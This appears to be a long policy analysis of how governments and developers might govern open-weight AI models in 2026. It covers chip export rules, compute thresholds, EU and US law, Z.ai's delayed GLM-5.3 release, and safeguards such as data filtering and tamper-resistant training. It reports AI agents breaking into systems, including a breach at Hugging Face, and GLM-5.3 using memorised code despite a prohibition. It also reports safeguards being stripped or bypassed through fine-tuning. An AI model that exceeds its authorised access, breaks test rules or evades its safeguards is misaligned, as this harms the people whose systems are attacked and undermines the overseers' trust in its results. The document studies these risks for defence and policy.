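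Followers need less time if they can also reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, they have a chance of overtaking the leaders only if they make their own discoveries faster than the leaders do.

*America First* (mtslive) draws a more hopeful argument from this. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying public American models, then slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, without a treaty. The essay describes this as speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models, and Chinese developers have also invented important techniques.

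Both effects could occur in turn. Followers would probably catch up with the paused leaders within months, since they are roughly that far behind now, and then progress more slowly once they had nothing better to copy. The leaders would have to decide whether to resume before anyone overtook them. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled the supply and use of AI chips could make a pause last at least a few years, tightening the limits on compute as algorithms improved.

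Such controls would restrain people who need to train a new frontier model but do little about those who already have good weights. If a follower published a model as capable as the ones the leaders had paused at, anyone could fine-tune it while the leaders waited. The leaders would therefore have to pause before their models had the abilities they were worried about, because pausing afterwards would only delay the day when everyone had them.

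## Can law still reach a model that anyone can download?

Nobody can delete a published model from every computer that holds a copy. But people need chips to train a model, a website to download it from and machines to run it on, and governments can regulate the companies that supply them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Other kinds of law also depend on where they are applied, and some points are much better than others.

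### From the chip to the user

Chips are the easiest thing to control because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November, targets these rentals. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,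 Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly half the usual estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the threshold and still train a useful model, but not one at the frontier.

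The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading the work over connected sites. It might avoid it by renting from several unrelated firms. The rule also exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social networks, but the same chips can be used for those systems or to train a language model. Officials will depend on what data centre operators know about their customers and are willing to disclose.

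None of this does much about a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and needs the memory of about 13 H100s, which is under 2% of the threshold.

The developer is the next point of control, and the last one at which a single order can cover every copy. Before publication, a government can demand tests, a delay or changes to the model. Afterwards, it can only punish the developer, which may make the developer more careful with its next release. The government also needs authority over the company. No American official could have ordered Z.ai to keep GLM-5.3 closed, and Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the United States has no legal tool for regulating published weights.

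A government can also order a download site to remove a model. Hugging Face, one such site, is an American company and would have to obey an American order. Casual users would then lose the simplest way to get the model, but people who had copies could post them elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people.

Hosting companies are a more promising target for regulation, at least for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A host can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access to models, and should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open models liable for foreseeable harm. The proposal draws on a revised EU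 directive under which commercial software suppliers can be liable for defects even when they aren't at fault. Liability would give hosts a reason to screen customers, but it wouldn't apply to someone who gives a model away for free. A company that rents out bare machines may see very little of what its customers run on them.

Business users are easy to regulate because they have offices, assets and reputations to lose. A law can require a bank or hospital to test the model it uses, whoever made it. Such laws deal with bad medical advice and careless handling of data, but most people planning attacks are not business users.

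The remaining option is to target the individual who misuses a model. Breaking into a bank is a crime whichever model the burglar uses, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sums up this approach as "Regulate conduct, not code". The approach makes sense when the damage is limited and the police can find the culprit. Weeks after the South Korean attacks, police were still working through addresses that the attacker had used as cover. After an engineered pandemic, a prison sentence would come far too late to prevent the harm.

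### How capable models get under a computing threshold

Laws on frontier AI usually apply to models that took more than a certain number of operations to train. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the Commerce Department chose this measure for a 2025 rule because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The measure also lets developers work out before training whether the law will cover them.

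| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations | Exemption ends above the threshold |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | 10²⁶ operations | No general exemption, but most are below the threshold |
| US control on exporting weights, January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Exempt |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | About 760 H100s | Covers chips, whatever they train |

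Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. If better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A developer could then publish a model with that capability without reaching either threshold.

Further training weakens the proxy faster. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 needed comparatively little more, so its total was roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet it matched a model that had led the field four months earlier. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds set before reasoning models arrived would have missed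 them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

Most of the computation behind a distilled model goes into training its teacher, the model it learns from, and is done by another developer. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. A small model can also do better on hard problems if its user lets it work for longer, which adds nothing to the computation counted as training.

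Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would catch R1, but it would also catch Marin's public research project, which poses no obvious danger. Ball points out that any fixed threshold will cover more developers as the frontier advances, including small firms that can't afford to comply. He would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally. This would cover a small but capable model from OpenAI or Google, but not a start-up that downloads good weights and improves them, because such a company might never count as a frontier developer. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better than either, though it would require mandatory capability tests.

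The 2025 control on exporting weights never applied to "published" weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. The government never enforced the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026 as part of the new chip rule.

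### The EU's exemption and its limits

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes an exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so many models that are only open-weight may qualify.

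Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts commercial use or requires large users to negotiate separately. This could affect the newest models from Alibaba and Moonshot, because the companies ask outside hosts of those models for a share of revenue.

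A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, so it can act on another model like R1 if it notices in time. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

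Some of these duties fit open weights badly. A developer can test a model before publishing it, but can't easily report incidents on computers it has no access to, and has little reason to guard the weights against theft once anyone can download them. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from the developer's work before release.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining these developers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but not these duties. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would end access to a closed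 model across the EU, but would remove little more than the official copy of an open one.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. The law makes no exception for open-weight models, but its compute threshold leaves most of them out. *Current Model Cards* finds that only a few models, all closed, have passed that threshold or are likely to have passed it.

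The revenue test excludes more of them. A start-up could in principle train an enormous model, publish it and avoid the heaviest duties because its revenue is below $500 million. Giving a model away also makes that threshold harder to reach. Of the developers that still publish weights, Meta most clearly has enough revenue.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its main duties begin in January 2027. Both laws are mostly about disclosure. They require a large American developer to explain how it assesses the dangers of a release, but they don't give the state a general power to approve or block it.

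### Washington and the Chinese models

In July 2024, the federal government's main study of open weights recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for the moment, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). By 2026, officials were much more worried, but mainly about models from China.

The strongest action the government took that year was against a closed American model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds for the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other was a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. It wasn't clear that they applied. A commentator on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked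 whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply.

The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. It was some months behind the American models and so not a full substitute, but no order from Washington could have withdrawn it. The order worked immediately on the kind of model that its developer could already monitor and withdraw.

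US officials have mostly threatened to act against Chinese models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that others may not supply with American technology without a licence. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A listing would make it harder for a company such as Moonshot to get chips, and so to build its next model. It wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading models the company has already released, because the list restricts exports to the company, not imports from it.

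One reason for the delay may be that American developers have begun to defend themselves against distillation. In October Anthropic reported that new measures had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in. They may slow the development of future Chinese models, but, like the Entity List, they do nothing about models that have already been published.

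Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. A House bill from October, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", as well as software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover ten named Chinese developers and "derivative models", including models fine-tuned or distilled from theirs. Zhou notes that neither was law by mid-October.

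The derivative clause is a sensible attempt to stop a supplier from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the Pentagon, but it would be hard to apply. The industry letter that Microsoft organised concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace, as Cursor's Composer 2 showed. The clause might even exclude some American models, if officials decided that synthetic data from a Chinese model had shaped them enough to make them derivatives.

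In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb replied that it runs mostly American models. The requirement might have applied to the government too, since Reuters had found in September that one of its websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

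All these measures depend on where a model comes from. A company could comply with all of them while running an American open model whose safeguards someone had removed. The administration's voluntary safety reviews don't cover this case either, because they apparently leave out open-weight models, as MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from the same checks.

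### Whom would a ban stop?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), another Lawfare analysis, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A ban could forbid people to publish a model, distribute it, run it for customers or possess it. These bans differ greatly in how many people the police would have to watch, because only a few companies publish near-frontier models, while anyone with a terabyte of storage can possess one.

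MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class, but wants to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's version of the usual objection, that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun laws. Criminals would still need a site to download the model from or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

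Of MacCarthy's two examples, guns and images of child sexual abuse, the images are the closer comparison because they are also files. Copying a file costs almost nothing, whereas someone has to make or smuggle each gun. Nearly every country bans these images. The bans haven't made them disappear, but they keep them off ordinary websites and let the police arrest people for having them. Enforcement against a banned model would be weaker, because the model would have legitimate users and probably some governments on its side.

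The effect would also depend on who wanted the model:

| User | Access today | Likely effect of an American ban |
|---|---|---|
| A company such as DoorDash | American servers | It stops using the model |
| An amateur or petty fraudster | A popular site or cheap hosted service | Many give up or use something weaker |
| An organised criminal group | Resellers, rented machines, stolen accounts | Some extra cost and delay |
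| A foreign intelligence service | Its own copies and hardware | None |

So the claim that only lawful users would obey a ban is too strong, but it is roughly right about the most capable attackers. The South Korean attacker, who probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, fits the third row, and an American ban would have done little to stop a reseller in another country. The second row may matter more for biological weapons, because amateurs far outnumber expert teams and the fear is that a model could make some amateurs dangerous. A ban that deterred most amateurs would help somewhat, as long as no equally helpful model was legally available.

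Another objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy also answers this, pointing out that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but they have to use the developer's service, where the developer may notice. The better answer is that an assessment can test the model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version that matters.

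A ban would harm lawful users. It would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, but would not have hindered the intruder. Brookings warns that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars and raise prices. Export controls on American open models would have a similar problem. A writer for Just Security points out that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy its openness, and would do little about misuse at home.

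Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the United States, the Constitution may be another obstacle. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, but people can't read weights the way they can read code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

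*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that closing access on its own moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. That seems right for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but less convincing for one that its developer hasn't yet published. An order to delay that release would bind only one company, and there would be no copies to track down and no existing users to lose access. But a government can give such an order only to developers within its jurisdiction, and most of the best open models come from developers in China.

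### Common rules or rival blocs?

Rules inside one country can reduce unregulated fragmentation there. If American hosts had to check their customers, a fraudster who relied on them would have to go elsewhere. But most of the measures of 2026 sort models by country of origin, so a federal agency that replaces Qwen with an American model does not necessarily get a safer one. Beijing has been considering its own limits on what foreigners can use. Such measures can divide the world into blocs while dangerous models keep circulating within each.

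Other countries would then have to choose. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, agrees with the House chairmen that China is repeating Huawei's strategy, and adds that the profit comes from selling everything that goes with the free weights. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the offer as a promise that developing nations can control their own digital infrastructure. Just Security argues that if the United States responded by shutting down its own open models, Chinese progress would probably continue and more of the world would build on Chinese models. Washington would then have less say over their safety than it has now.

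International agreement has not gone far. On 24 July all 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, adopted a statement in Chengdu, China, supporting the development of open-source AI. Sun (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, stresses that the United States and China both signed it. MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026) reports that the statement calls for "strong security safeguards". But APEC's commitments aren't binding, and governments could read that phrase very differently. The statement shows that neither the United States nor China was ready to oppose open models in principle, though both were considering how to restrict them that same month.

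Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September was a better opportunity. MacCarthy had hoped that AI safety talks due to begin that month would start cooperation on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The two governments' next actions show little sign of a shared standard for open models. Beijing announced draft export controls in October, and Washington issued its chip rule in November.

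Hedlin, writing as the summit opened, argues that agreement would be easier if both countries published frontier models. Most of the capable open models are now Chinese, so an American proposal to regulate them looks like an attempt to hold back a competitor. If both countries had something to give up, their promises would be comparable. Hedlin also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. MacCarthy would use access to the American market as leverage by requiring every model sold there to meet the same safety rules. Hedlin's and MacCarthy's proposals are compatible, and both treat American and Chinese models alike.

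MacCarthy thinks cooperation between China and the United States can last if the common interest is clear, narrow and technical, and notes that their police already work together against scam centres. A joint rule on models that could help someone start a pandemic would fit that description, since a pandemic would harm both countries. An agreement between the two governments could at first cover most open models close to the frontier, because nearly all of them come from Chinese or American companies. It would cover fewer as training became cheaper and developers in other countries reached the same abilities.

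## Can powerful models be released openly with less danger?

Any national or bilateral rule about releases needs a way to tell which models are safe to publish. Developers will also want to know how to make a model safer before publishing it. Z.ai faced both problems on its own in August 2026. Its new model, GLM-5.3, had become better at attacking software than the company expected, so Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks before publishing them.

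### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from the later stages of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process. Z.ai used reinforcement learning, and some of the practice tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so the company meant to improve that skill. It did not expect such a large improvement in the next step, which is turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and gives these results:

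| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a flaw and confirm that it is real | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as it can towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attacks within six hours each (869 tasks) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners would have access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Wagner had some connection to the company, since Concordia AI and Z.ai had jointly written a risk framework for open models. OpenAI had also delayed its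 own open-weight model in July 2025 to do more safety work.

Several Chinese organisations had already tested GLM-5.3 with Z.ai. ChinaTechNews names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) rates 1,097 of these as medium-to-high severity, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* gives a more severe rating, critical or high, to more than 1,000. Z.ai opened a public ledger to track the flaws. According to the technology site news.baeke.info (2026), the ledger listed 53 as disclosed and the other 2,383 as under embargo.

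The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the German article *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### What two weeks could achieve

Two weeks was far too short to repair the flaws the model had found. Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to clear the embargoed ones before the weights came out, and security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a single flaw. After the release, anyone with enough hardware could use the model to look for the flaws that remained.

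It was also too short for government testers to assess the model at their usual pace. CAISI had taken 22 days from release to finish assessing GLM-5.2, and it published its GLM-5.3 assessment 20 days after the weights came out. Z.ai could have given CAISI or another foreign institute early access, but press reports named only Chinese partners.

Two weeks might have been enough to improve the safeguards. Baptista and Chen list three: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the effects of the training are included in the released weights, and Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

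Z.ai's page for the released model repeats the scores from the launch and mentions neither safeguards nor anything that the company changed during the delay. Either Z.ai left the model's hacking ability as it was, or it changed the model and did not publish new measurements. Outside tests suggest that the safeguards remained weak:

- Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.
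- The security firm Irregular tested the official release on its 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

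Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Irregular's result is less damning than it sounds, because security firms have legitimate reasons to run such exercises and Z.ai wanted its model to help with authorised testing. But CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks, so this weakness was no surprise. By the time Japan's institute published its results on 30 October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, someone had already used the model in the campaign against South Korean financial firms.

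The delay therefore gave some defenders a short head start and set a useful precedent for other Chinese developers, but there is little sign that it made the model safer.

### The argument over the release

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded three days after the announcement in *The Defender's Window*, which describes the breach at Hugging Face as a preview of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do and sets out steps organisations can take to protect themselves. He linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models and its own agents had carried out the breach, which gave critics two easy replies, but neither fact shows that he was wrong about open models.

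Supporters of openness saw the same release as good news for defenders. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have the best tools too, not just the organisations a closed developer chooses. It offered to scan their code for free under a programme called Open Source Shield. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, agrees that the model could give companies a cheaper way to find their own weaknesses.

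DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 had never reached the final step on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's result was weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which had scored far higher on the same benchmark and could build complete attacks.

*when guardrails go wrong*, an earlier piece from the same publisher, argues more generally that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and so makes it safer. GLM-5.3 supports the first half of this argument. Governments, competitors and security firms could all examine the model without asking Z.ai, and they quickly found its safeguards inadequate. But Z.ai can act on their findings only in its next version.

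### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since users can remove refusals, a sturdier approach is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and other institutions. They worked on knowledge related to biological threats:

1. An automatic filter searched the training text for terms associated with such threats and set aside the documents that contained them.
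2. A small language model read the documents that had been set aside and judged which ones really dealt with the subject. The researchers removed those.
3. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.
4. They then tried to put the knowledge back, by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps.

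The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning well. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning, and filtering outperformed those tested in the study by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering also took less than 1% of the computing used for training, too little to be a major obstacle.

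The protection has a serious gap. Filtering removes knowledge from a model but not the ability to read and reason, so the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. The gap matters more as models improve, because a very capable model might also work out some missing facts from ordinary biology. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as the filtered models.

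The hardest test used 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. The study shows that filtering makes it much more expensive to restore the knowledge, but a rich and patient group could spend more than the researchers did. Most amateurs could not, and they are the people a biology model seems most likely to make newly dangerous.

Filtering works better for removing facts than for removing skills. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports difficulty removing broad behaviours by deleting the examples that seemed responsible. Filtering would be similarly difficult for GLM-5.3, because it got much of its skill at attacking software from practice rather than from particular documents. Even if Z.ai had left out the tasks that rewarded finding flaws, a model that is good at programming has to understand why programs fail, which is also useful for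 attacks. A developer can delete most writing about dangerous biological viruses without making a programming assistant worse, but removing hacking ability would probably also remove some of the programming ability that customers pay for.

### Training a model to resist changes

Another approach is to make safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material and measures how much harmful ability the copy gains. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would add less, while continuing to train on ordinary tasks to keep the model useful. After many rounds with different simulated attacks, harmful fine-tuning should make little progress.

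The protection covers only the kinds of attack included in the simulation. Qi and colleagues re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat protections that had looked solid. They also warned that the tests can easily mislead. A developer may report that its model survived every attack it tried, but a real attacker can try others and needs only one to work.

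Özcan and colleagues also mention machine unlearning, which tries to erase selected knowledge from a finished model, and a form of encryption that lets only people with a key modify the weights. They describe all these methods as early-stage, and it is unclear whether unlearning can withstand deliberate retraining.

Modular training may work better. Developers try to confine one kind of knowledge to a particular part of the network during training, so that they can delete that part before publishing the rest. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested a version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed its biology knowledge, restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a standard unlearning method. With this approach, a developer could train once, keep the full model for vetted customers and publish the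 reduced one, whereas filtering the data would require two training runs. However, seven times as many steps may still be few, and the result comes from a model far below the frontier.

| Method | When the developer applies it | Evidence that it survives fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | At the end of training | Poor |
| Unlearning | After training | Usually poor |
| Tamper-resistant training | After the main training | Good against simulated attacks, unreliable against others |
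| Modular training | Throughout, with a deletion before release | Promising, on small models |
| Filtering the data | Before training | Best so far, for factual knowledge in small models |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025), a survey to which AISI contributed, lists 16 unsolved problems, ranging from choosing training data to tracking what happens to models after release. The survey calls for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. When a developer claims that its model resists tampering, outsiders often can't tell how hard anyone tried to break it.

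### Publishing something weaker

A developer can also publish a less capable model and withhold its best one. Z.ai did this briefly in August, when it released GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion weights) while still withholding the main model (753 billion). Meta does this routinely.

The method works only if other people can't easily make up the difference, and GLM-5.3 gives reason to worry that they might. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June. Z.ai more than doubled the score on ExploitBench through further training alone. That took a skilled team, many practice tasks and an undisclosed amount of computing, so few outsiders could have repeated it quickly. But the published weights of GLM-5.2 were a much better starting point for building a hacking model than one would expect from its test scores.

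Testers therefore need to estimate what a model could do after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI attempted this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the models.

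This is probably the most useful test a developer can run before an open release, because it measures the model an attacker would end up with. The result still depends on the skill and budget of the people doing the training. Training methods also improve, so a model that passed in 2025 might fail in 2026.

### Three proposals for deciding what may be published

In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks publishing model weights makes no difference to that risk. His second worry is that people will misuse models or that models will pursue the wrong aims, and he thinks open weights may well increase these dangers. He does not accept the industry letter's claim that wide access necessarily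 helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects an attack to take far less time than the years needed to prepare a defence.

Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help against attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

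Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its weights would go only to researchers with checked credentials, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

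*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October policy brief from the Manhattan Institute, proposes giving the leading American developers the safe harbour from competition law that they want, so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, any company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

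| Question | Anthropic | Özcan and colleagues | Manhattan Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Names nobody | Developers, by methods and thresholds from public institutes | Independent evaluators |
| What stops a release? | Dangerous results on cyber, biological or alignment tests, with no set threshold | Crossing a threshold, which moves the model to restricted access | Failing the evaluation |
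| What about developers abroad? | Testing must be global and include China | Institutes agree on common standards | The trade doesn't bind them, but American models compete with theirs |
| How does it avoid protecting the leaders? | Closed models face the same tests, and less capable ones are exempt | Public bodies draw the lines | The leaders must give models away |

Restricted downloads have failed before. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. If 200 researchers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one leaks it is 63%. Sandboxes avoid this problem by keeping the weights with the developer, but they also prevent some of the research that people want open weights for.

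A rule based on tests also needs tests that measure the right ability. In one of Irregular's experiments, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws the researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code the model had memorised during training contributed to the result. When a separate test explicitly prohibited using memorised code, the model repeatedly used it anyway. A regulator who saw only the scores might overestimate how well such a model would do on unfamiliar code and block it unnecessarily. Reading the records of each run takes longer but would catch this mistake.

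### Developers who stay outside the system

None of the three proposals could have stopped Z.ai in August. Anthropic's comes closest in principle, since it would require China to take part. Amodei and MacCarthy both think China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. That reasoning is weaker for hacking, because each government may value hacking capabilities for its own use.

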